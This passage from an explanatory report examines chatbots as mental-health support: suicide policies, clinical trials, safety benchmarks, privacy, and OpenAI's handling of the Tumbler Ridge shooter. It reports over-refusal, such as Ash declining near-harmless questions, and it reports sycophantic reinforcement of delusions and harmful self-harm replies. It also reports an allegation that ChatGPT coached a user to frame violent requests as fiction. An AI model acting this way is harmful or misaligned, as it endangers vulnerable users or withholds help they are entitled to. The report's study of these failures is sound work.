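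However, a mistaken or outdated summary affects many later conversations. Someone who has recovered, or who really is writing a novel about suicide, could keep getting cautious replies for weeks. The time limit matters for this reason and because the summaries record some of the most sensitive information a person can share.

The summaries also cannot help a teenager who opens a new account in the middle of a crisis, because the system has no history to use.

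According to Mowshowitz, the latest Model Spec, from October 2026, also contains several new pages on how the model should use a user's history without overgeneralising from it. This guidance covers all subjects, including grief.

### Whether refusal would be safer

The Raines' lawyers present the old refusal rule as a safeguard that OpenAI removed. The rule would probably have prevented some of the conversations they describe if ChatGPT had followed it consistently, since users are less likely to make a chatbot their only confidant when it refuses to discuss suicide.

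The clinical objection to a flat refusal is that it can leave a suicidal person alone when they ask for help. They may be telling somebody for the first time, and a reply like "I can't answer that" could confirm their fear that the subject is shameful or that nobody wants to hear it. Clinicians are generally taught that asking a person directly about suicide does not make it more likely. OpenAI's rule against changing the subject is consistent with this advice.

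What the person is asking also matters. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which psychiatrists and clinical psychologists helped sort 30 questions about suicide by risk. They rated a request for advice from someone with suicidal thoughts as medium risk, and questions about how to carry out a suicide as the highest risk. A chatbot is clearly right to refuse questions about how to do it, but refusing a request for advice turns away someone who may be looking for a reason to live.

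But unlike a trained person, a supportive chatbot can't see whether someone is safe, and it may become a substitute for the people who could. Axios raises the option of no longer letting chatbots act as therapists, or no longer designing them to resemble people. These changes might reduce dependence without requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide.

The family's demand is narrower than a return to the 2022 rule, since they want conversations to end when users discuss methods. Ending the chat would prevent a user from weakening the model's safeguards through repeated attempts. But it would also cut off someone who may be in immediate danger, and they could open a new chat. A better option would be for a separate classifier to block any answer about methods while the chatbot keeps encouraging the person to contact somebody. The classifier need not become less reliable as the chat gets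 longer.

The February and October 2025 versions of the Model Spec tell the model to offer support and to recommend immediate help if the danger is imminent, but they do not specify when it should try something else if encouraging the user to seek help fails. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times.

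## Chatbots as mental-health support: what studies found

Advice to see a professional only helps people who can get an appointment. About 137 million Americans live in areas short of mental-health professionals, and median waits for psychiatric care range from 43 to 67 days, according to *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026). Only 48 per cent of Americans who need care receive it, and the others often go without because of cost, stigma or a lack of services, according to *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025).

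ChatGPT is free and has no waiting list. It may also reduce the problem of stigma. Research cited in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) found that people disclose sadness more readily, and worry less about being judged, when they believe they are talking to a computer.

### How many people already use chatbots for support

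Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental-health help, according to a study reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). Among users in severe distress, the share was almost half. Almost one in five adolescents ask chatbots for mental-health advice, according to *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026).

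These figures can be reconciled with OpenAI's finding that relationships and personal reflection account for only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages, because the surveys counted people rather than messages. Someone who asked about panic attacks once last winter and sent hundreds of messages about work would count fully in a survey but add only one message on the subject to OpenAI's count.

In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), most people who had asked a chatbot about their health wanted a quick answer, but some, particularly younger adults, did so partly because they had trouble affording or getting care. Uninsured people were more likely than others to ask a chatbot for mental-health advice.

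People with little access to care would therefore lose the most if companies blocked mental-health conversations again. That is a strong argument against a blanket filter, but it doesn't show that the chatbots help. Opinion surveys can't replace trials on that question, and their results differ. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than think they help. But Moore and colleagues cite a survey of people with diagnosed conditions in which more than half of those who had used a chatbot for support found it helpful, and 9 per cent had received incorrect, offensive or otherwise bad replies.

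### The Therabot trial

The best-known treatment trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. They trained it on model conversations between therapists and patients, written by a team that included a psychiatrist and a psychologist. The journal NEJM AI published the results in March 2025.

The researchers recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to an eight-week waiting list. For the first four weeks, the app prompted people to chat every day, and for the next four they could use it as they liked. They talked to it for about six hours on average. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*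 (2025).

Dartmouth reported average reductions of 51 per cent in symptoms of depression, 31 per cent in anxiety and 19 per cent in concerns about weight and body image. These percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) gives the more useful comparison for depression, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waiting list, so the benefit was

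6.13 − 2.63 = 3.5 points.

That is slightly more than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues give as the smallest change likely to matter to a patient. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are not getting treatment yet and may put off looking for other help, while the Therabot group had daily prompts and a research team's attention. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recommend that future trials compare Therabot with another activity and with the same amount of therapy from a person.

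The trial also had a lot of human supervision. The researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. A second model checked the conversations for signs of crisis, and clinicians reviewed every message Therabot sent. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a bad reply, such as one that gave medical advice.

The trial had 15 safety interventions among 106 people, or about one for every seven. At the same rate, a chatbot with a million such users would need about 140,000 interventions in eight weeks, or 2,500 a day. ChatGPT has far more users than that, nobody has screened them, and no clinician reads the replies. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

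The trial shows that a language model can help to treat depression under close supervision, but it provides little evidence about what happens when people use ChatGPT on their own. A general-purpose chatbot isn't necessarily worse at conversation than a specialised one. In *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a set of mental-health tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 4.95 out of 5 for qualities such as empathy and helpfulness, while six specialised models scored between 3.14 and 3.55. But on another test in the same study, GPT-5.1 scored lower on safety than several specialised models.

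### Trials of general-purpose models

Kuta and colleagues ran one of the few randomised trials of ChatGPT itself. They recruited 185 adults online who were not in psychiatric treatment, and analysed the 147 who properly completed the first questionnaire. One group of 60 talked to ChatGPT, mostly using GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them, nine times over three weeks. A second group of 44 used ChatMind, an app based on a short talking therapy that focuses on solutions. The remaining 43 used neither. The table shows how much more each chatbot group changed than the untreated group.

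| Measure | ChatGPT | ChatMind |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (0 to 27) | −2.47 | −2.67 |
| Anxiety (0 to 21) | −1.41 | −1.98 |
| Well-being (0 to 25) | +1.02 | +0.64 |

The result is encouraging but tentative. Only the improvements in depression were statistically significant, and both were below 3.3 points. On a second depression questionnaire, which also asks how far symptoms interfere with daily life, neither group improved significantly. The comparison between ChatGPT and no treatment was exploratory, so the researchers did not correct it for the number of tests they ran. Fifty-five of the 147 people did not complete the final survey.

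ChatMind did not do significantly better than ChatGPT, but the trial was too small to show that the two were equally good. Its results are compatible with a moderate advantage for either.

The UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues was much larger, but it found no lasting benefit from discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o. Its comparison group also talked to GPT-4o, but about hobbies, whereas Kuta's comparison group did not talk to a chatbot. Some of the improvement in Kuta's trial may have come from regular conversation on any topic. But the trials also differed in length, since Luettgau's participants had only one conversation.

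A model's instructions may also matter. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) describes a pilot trial with 60 Afghan women that compared ordinary GPT-4, a version instructed to listen supportively and avoid intrusive questions, and a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly only with the supportive version. With about 20 women in each group, the trial is too small to rely on, but it justifies a larger one.

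*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is a review of 66 studies of general-purpose models in mental-health care. Only seven of the studies collected new data as people used the models, and more than half used invented cases. In pooled studies of screening, GPT-4 detected 83 per cent of people with a condition, but the researchers would expect the result of a new study to fall anywhere from 2 to 100 per cent. They concluded that the evidence did not support routine unsupervised use. Their review left out self-help outside clinical care, which is how most people use ChatGPT for mental-health support.

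It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months, but it did not separate modern language models from older chatbots with scripted replies.

### Tests of stigma and of replies to delusions

Trials measure whether people feel better on average, and can easily miss a rare but dangerous reply. Safety tests look for such replies directly.

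Moore and colleagues began with ten professional guidelines for therapists, which include not stigmatising patients and not going along with delusions. They then ran two experiments on GPT-4o and four versions of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model.

In the first test, the models read descriptions of invented people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or everyday troubles. They then answered questions from an American survey on stigma, such as whether they would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38 per cent of the time and the largest Llama model 75 per cent. The models showed no stigma towards people with everyday troubles, and most showed more towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. Because a chatbot has no colleagues or neighbours, its survey answers may not predict how it treats a user who mentions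 a diagnosis, a weakness the researchers acknowledge.

The second experiment was closer to real use. A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and the researchers also inserted them into transcripts of real therapy. GPT-4o and the newer Llama models replied appropriately less than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for 16 human therapists. The models did well on mania, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately to delusions only about 45 per cent of the time. In one message, the user claimed to be dead and was puzzled that people were treating them normally. Every model invited the user to say more without telling them they were alive.

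A single reply is a harsh test, because a therapist might also begin by asking such a patient to say more. Still, the human therapists did far better under the same kind of scoring. The models had detailed instructions based on the guidelines, which improved their results considerably, so an ordinary user without such instructions might get worse replies.

Five chatbots that the public could use for therapy did no better, and only about half of their replies were appropriate. The only one from a dedicated therapy platform did worst. Each chatbot gave just ten replies, but the result is a reason not to assume that a product is safe because its maker calls it a therapist.

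### Suicide questions at different levels of risk

Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with 30 suicide-related questions that clinicians had sorted by risk. They put each question to each chatbot 100 times, for a total of 9,000 answers, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025). The chatbots avoided direct answers to the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude reliably answered the lowest-risk ones. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that the chatbots were inconsistent on questions between these extremes.

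Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test on newer models. They also tested Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. The table shows how often each model answered directly, by the clinicians' rating of the question. (For low-risk questions, the averages of the three GPT models all lay between 89 and 93 per cent.)

| Model | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
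| GPT-5 | 100% | 89–93% | 62% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 89–93% | 69% | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 89–93% | 66% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53% | 65% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Ash | 5% | 27% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones, when it should have done the reverse. Its 14 per cent answer rate in the most dangerous category came from a single question, which it answered 81 per cent of the time. Ash avoided this problem but over-refused the most, rarely answering even questions that clinicians considered almost harmless, such as one about national statistics.

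The test does not measure whether an answer was good. A direct reply to someone who asks how to cope with suicidal thoughts may be what they need, but a careless one could get the same score.

A second test measured harm using prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. On suicide and self-harm, 12 per cent of GPT-5's replies were harmful, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-5.1, 29 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 0.4 per cent for Ash. When the researchers added that the request was for a presentation, GPT-5.1's rate rose to 54 per cent and Ash's to 10 per cent. All the models did nearly perfectly on two other tests, one of which repeatedly tried to get round their safeguards.

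Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so independent replication would be valuable. They also tested the general-purpose models through the developers' API, so the results don't reflect protections in the ChatGPT app, such as routing. These objections apply less to the comparison between GPT models, which shows that a newer version isn't always safer.

The same team checked 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Reviewers confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that its separate classifier had missed, and found that the chatbot had given crisis resources in all but three. In a random sample of 600 conversations there were six such cases, all handled correctly. The researchers calculate from this sample that failures affect at most 0.5 per cent of all conversations, but most of those conversations carried no risk. For a person in danger, the relevant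 figure is how often Ash fails in the six risky ones. Even if it failed in 39 per cent of such cases, the chance of six successes in a row would be

0.61⁶ ≈ 5%.

The larger check makes so high a rate unlikely, but the random sample can't rule it out.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5-mini in mental-health conversations. Scores for detecting a crisis rose from 8.03 to 8.95 out of 10, but scores for safe advice fell from 9.79 to 9.28, and from 9.68 to 7.64 in a scenario about panic attacks. Empathy hardly changed, even though users had protested that they missed GPT-4o's warmth.

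In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry laboratory reported on tests in which testers posed as teenagers in conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots often responded well to an explicit mention of suicide in a short exchange, but missed hints spread over a longer one. ChatGPT for Teens still fell short of Common Sense Media's standard in 2026.

The newest OpenAI model that Stamatis and colleagues tested dates from December 2025, so the results may not hold for ChatGPT at the end of 2026.

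### Delusions that grow during chatbot use

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Since 2025, newspapers have used the phrase "AI psychosis" for cases in which delusions grew over weeks of conversation with a chatbot. The phrase isn't a diagnosis, and it combines the claim that a chatbot can trigger a psychotic illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well with the claim that it can reinforce existing delusions.

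The most detailed evidence for the first claim comes from case reports. Joseph Pierre and colleagues, in *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the idea and assured her she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but relapsed three months later after stopping it. She had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis, so the chatbot was at most one cause among several.

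Case reports also cannot show whether psychosis has become more common. Roughly 25 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would develop one each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would talk to it as they became ill, and some would do so all night because they were sleepless and preoccupied with one idea. Their heavy use would then look like the cause of the illness. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania has the same limitation.

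Researchers in Denmark, led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have been harmful, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be higher, because clinicians rarely asked about chatbots, or lower, because the notes reflect only clinicians' impressions. Since these people were already psychiatric patients, the study bears mainly on the second claim. The researchers also found mentions of patients using chatbots constructively.

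In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusional belief becomes more extreme over 12 messages. All the models tended to go along with the belief rather than challenge it, to varying degrees. They suggested help or caution in only about a third of the replies where it was appropriate, and did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion. The users were invented, so the study measures the models' behaviour and not its effect on people.

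Together with Moore's results, this makes it fairly likely that chatbots can strengthen existing delusions. Sycophancy is a plausible mechanism, because a person whose friends have started to express doubts can get agreement from a chatbot at any hour. Whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is still unknown. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the dates in chat logs with medical records, to see whether the strange ideas first appeared in the user's messages or in the chatbot's.

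Whether chatbots trigger mental illness or only worsen it matters more for deciding who needs protection than for judging safety. A chatbot that only worsens an existing illness can still delay treatment, and longer delays are associated with worse recovery. If chatbots mainly worsen existing illness, careful detection of early signs would prevent much of the harm, but if they also trigger it, people with no warning signs are at risk too.

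### What professional bodies and clinicians advise

In November 2025, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory telling the public not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for care from a qualified professional. Moore and colleagues also conclude that language models should not replace therapists. One of their reasons is that the relationship between therapist and client depends, in their view, on human qualities, such as having something at stake. This reason would hold however well models scored on tests. They think models are better suited to administrative work and to training, where a model can play a patient.

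Evidence on safety is also limited. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a review in which only two trials had explicitly monitored harmful events, although newer trials have begun to do so.

Other clinicians favour guided use. In MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health says there is little evidence of benefit and the safety concerns are serious, but notes that many patients already combine therapy with a chatbot. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, also hopes that human therapists and software can work together.

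Guidance could correct mistakes that a general safety rule would miss. Someone with OCD may ask ChatGPT twenty times a day whether they locked the door or could have harmed somebody. Each reassuring answer seems kind and would pass most safety tests, but repeated reassurance tends to keep the disorder going. A therapist who knew about the habit could ask the patient to stop, or help them write instructions telling the chatbot not to reassure them.

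Software can supply part of this supervision, though it can't visit a patient or admit them to hospital. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a separate safety layer that determines when a conversation needs escalating. The layer improved the responses of two models, particularly a freely downloadable one, without making the conversations feel less supportive.

Many people turn to ChatGPT because they have no clinician to guide them, which makes guided use difficult. Kuta and colleagues suggest chatbots for people with less severe symptoms who are waiting for therapy or cannot afford it. A clinic could offer these patients a chatbot and a fortnightly phone call from a nurse, which would take far less staff time than therapy. A trial comparing this with the chatbot alone would also help show how much of Therabot's success depended on the people monitoring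 it.

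## Privacy, advertising and warning others

A nurse who phones a patient has a professional duty to keep what the patient says confidential, but OpenAI has no such duty when someone types the same words into ChatGPT. It has a privacy policy instead, with exceptions for legal demands and safety.

### What happens to a chat

OpenAI keeps a conversation on its servers until the user deletes it, then normally erases it within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for legal or security reasons. OpenAI may train later models on chats from personal accounts unless the user switches this off, and deleting a chat can't undo training already done.

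Staff may read some chats. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who assess conversations that the company's automated systems flag. The reviewers have limited access and must keep what they read confidential, but they may still read a violent fantasy that someone describes to ChatGPT.

Lawsuits can override the deletion schedule. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered hundreds of millions of conversations, according to *Sam Altman Warns ChatGPT Isn't Legally Confidential for Therapy Conversations*. It stopped applying to new chats that September, but the court later told OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The users who wrote them were not involved in the dispute. Removing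 names does little to protect the privacy of someone who has described their job, town and affair.

A court can also order a company to hand over one person's chats. In April 2026 a California judge gave OpenAI four days to give an alleged stalker's chat logs to his former girlfriend's lawyers (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

Police and other government agencies also request users' chats. OpenAI received 13 requests for chat content in the second half of 2024. A year later, it received 75 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

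| Period | Chat content | Other account data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

Government requests for content rose elevenfold in 18 months. They remain very rare for a product with a billion weekly users. But the table leaves out private lawsuits, one of which affected far more people than all the government requests combined.

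### Altman's case for an AI privilege

A therapist's notes have stronger protection. American courts recognise a privilege that lets patients keep what they tell a licensed psychotherapist out of evidence. The Supreme Court established it for federal cases in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). A police officer had gone to counselling after shooting a man dead, and the man's family wanted the counsellor's notes. The court refused, reasoning that patients would not speak openly if a court could read the notes later, so much of this evidence would never exist without the privilege.

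Altman wants similar protection for conversations with AI. Business Insider reported that he raised the idea of "some version of AI privilege" in an interview with The Atlantic. According to Quartz, he later said that young people especially use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach. He also called it "very screwed up" that a lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over those conversations.

The Supreme Court's reasoning applies less well to chatbots than Altman suggests. Millions of people already confide in ChatGPT without any privilege, so the evidence exists anyway, and a privilege would hide it from courts. But users may confide less as they learn about the court orders, and those with no therapist would lose the most.

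Protecting chats would also raise the question of what the provider gives in return. A licensing board can punish a therapist who misuses what a patient says, but no such board oversees OpenAI. It would also be hard to decide which chats to protect, because one conversation can move from help with a spreadsheet to advice about a divorce and back.

A badly drafted privilege could also protect the company from its own users. Adam Raine's parents based their case on his chats. If OpenAI could invoke the privilege, it might keep evidence of ChatGPT's behaviour out of court. A law could avoid this by letting only the user, or the user's estate after death, invoke the privilege, with exceptions for threats to life and claims against the provider. Such a privilege seems defensible, at least for conversations about health and distress.

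Even a well-designed legal privilege for chats would only limit what courts can demand. It would not stop a company from training on a chat or using it to choose advertisements, or stop hackers from stealing it.

### Shared links and leaks

In the summer of 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations, some about mental health and relationships, turned up in Google searches. Their users had created a link to share the chat and ticked a box that let search engines find it. Many had apparently not understood what the box did, and OpenAI removed it. Weeks later, it emerged that search engines had indexed hundreds of thousands of shared Grok conversations, although xAI had not given those users such a box.

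In 2024 a hacker stole a database from Muah.AI, a companion chatbot that allowed sexual chat. The database contained about 1.9 million email addresses, along with users' descriptions of the partners they wanted. Some of the descriptions involved children. Many of the addresses included a real name, which exposed those users to blackmail.

OpenAI has a much larger security team than a small erotic service, but it also holds far more data about each person. The safest protection is to keep less of it. A company that allows erotic chat could delete those conversations after a few days by default and store them separately from any identity documents it collects for age checks. Deletion would conflict with safety measures that depend on chat history, such as OpenAI's safety summaries, and would leave families like the Raines with less evidence.

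### Advertising on intimate chats

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose which advertisements and posts they see on its services. Someone who chats about hiking may see advertisements for boots. Users could opt out only by not talking to the chatbot. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta promised not to use conversations about subjects including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation to target advertisements.

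That list does not fully cover relationship advice. A woman can ask Meta AI how to leave her husband without mentioning her health or sexual orientation. If advertisements for divorce lawyers and small flats then appear on the family's shared tablet, her husband may work out what she has been asking.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. It also said that advertisers would not see conversations and that ads would not affect ChatGPT's answers.

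These rules are stricter than Meta's in one respect, because they keep advertisements out of sensitive conversations altogether. They still depend on a classifier to recognise which conversations are sensitive, and a user who asks for a cheap hotel tonight may be planning a holiday or leaving a violent partner. A rule about where advertisements appear also does not by itself determine whether a conversation about panic attacks can influence the advertisement shown beside a recipe the following week.

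Advertising also lets OpenAI earn more from longer conversations, which only add to its costs when a subscriber pays a flat fee. Emotional reliance would then be profitable even if advertisers never saw the chats.

### Tumbler Ridge

In 2026 OpenAI faced the opposite accusation, that it had told too few people about a user's chats. On 10 February, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and took her own life. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

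OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account the previous June. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company's vice president of global policy explained that an automated system had detected the account, and that human reviewers had decided not to tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). Van Rootselaar also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

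The letter described a new referral rule, which OpenAI had begun developing some months earlier. Reviewers no longer need evidence that a user discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If OpenAI found the banned account today, it would refer it. The risk must still be "imminent and credible", so the rule mainly changes the evidence OpenAI requires.

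Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*.

By then the family of a badly injured girl had sued for negligence, and more lawsuits followed. Some allege that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The province sued in San Francisco on 21 September. It wants money for costs such as a replacement school and mental-health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff, a claim based on what whistleblowers told the Wall Street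 Journal (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*).

The husband of the murdered educational assistant alleges that managers rejected the recommendation twice, and that ChatGPT later advised Van Rootselaar to present violent requests as fiction. In its December motion to dismiss, OpenAI denied that Altman was involved or that its reputation influenced the decision, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). It also said that ChatGPT had refused more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. Like the 100 referrals in the Raine case, these figures show how much warning the company had.

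British Columbia argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but the call would have come eight months beforehand, and police already knew of the attacker. They had visited the home over her mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A report from OpenAI could have changed how they saw that history, or it could have made no difference.

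After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the province's attorney general said that OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026). In early December a federal judge decided that most of the chats could be made public, with specific guidance on weapons and explosives redacted. The shooter was dead and the people seeking her chats were largely her victims, so keeping the chats private mainly protected OpenAI.

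### Whether a therapist's duty fits

In its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist would have, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company has made a similar argument in a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A hearing on the Tumbler Ridge motion is due on 11 February 2027.

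This is in tension with Altman's wish for a therapist's confidentiality, though it doesn't strictly contradict it, because the lawyers are describing current law and Altman wants it changed. But a legislature that gave OpenAI the privilege would have good reason to impose the duty too.

That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist could have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He asked campus police to detain the student, but they let the student go, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. The student killed her two months later. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of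 violence. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking another step. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and other states have their own versions of the duty.

People usually have no legal duty to protect strangers from a third person. *Tarasoff* made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with patients. OpenAI's best argument against having such a duty is probably that it has not taken the user on for treatment, even though ChatGPT may have access to a user's secrets for longer than many therapists do.

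The requirement of an identifiable victim also helps OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because the company says more than 10,000 of the messages never mentioned the school or any plaintiff. The alleged stalker's case is closer to *Tarasoff*. According to the complaint, OpenAI's system deactivated his account in August 2025, and a reviewer restored it the next day even though his chats named the people he was targeting. His former girlfriend also alleges that she reported him to OpenAI and that it did nothing.

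Psychiatrists objected in *Tarasoff* that they couldn't reliably predict violence. For OpenAI the problem is far larger. Suppose that 1,000 of a billion users are planning serious violence, and that a classifier flags 90 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 dangerous people and about a million others. If reviewers then kept 90 per cent of the real cases and dismissed 99 per cent of the false ones, the police would hear about 810 dangerous users and 10,000 harmless ones. The share of correct reports would be

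810 / (810 + 10,000) ≈ 7.5%,

or about one in 13. The rates are invented, but as with the self-harm classifier, most alarms are false because real cases are so rare.

A false report to the police can do serious harm. Some new parents with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of hurting their baby, which horrify them and which they don't act on. A mother who describes such a thought to ChatGPT needs to be reassured that it is a known symptom and referred to treatment. A police visit could frighten her out of telling anyone again.

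OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every five million weekly users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure and did not say how many led to arrests or charges. One news story that OpenAI cited as a success was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Whether or not he is guilty, a user's messages without the replies are poor evidence of what the user intended.

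The burden of false alarms is a strong argument against making OpenAI liable for every dangerous user it fails to detect. The argument is much weaker once trained staff have read the chats and recommended calling the police, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege happened, because by then the company has separated the user from the harmless majority. A duty limited to such cases would be manageable, but a company could avoid it by employing fewer reviewers. The law would therefore also have to require a reasonable level of monitoring, which would mean staff reading more people's private chats.

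Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes plans, announced on 30 October, for ChatGPT to end conversations with users fixated on violence and for OpenAI to pause their accounts if this happens repeatedly. Ending a chat is less drastic than calling the police, but it does not alert anyone in the user's life to the danger. OpenAI has promised its first safety report on these measures for early 2027.

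### Trusted contacts

OpenAI has chosen to involve friends and relatives, rather than the police, when users may harm themselves. In September 2025 it did not report suicidal users to the police, on privacy grounds, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025). On 7 May 2026 it began offering adults a feature called Trusted Contact.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature in which a user nominates one other adult, who must accept within a week. Automated systems then look for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. If they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers aims to assess the situation in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message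 by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. The message, which contains no chat text, names the user, says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in.

Alerting a trusted contact avoids much of the difficulty with the duty to warn. The user agreed in advance and chose whom to alert, and a false alarm usually leads only to an awkward phone call, so OpenAI can reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need to contact the police. In *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI also promises that no reviewer will see the conversation for this purpose unless the user has first received the warning.

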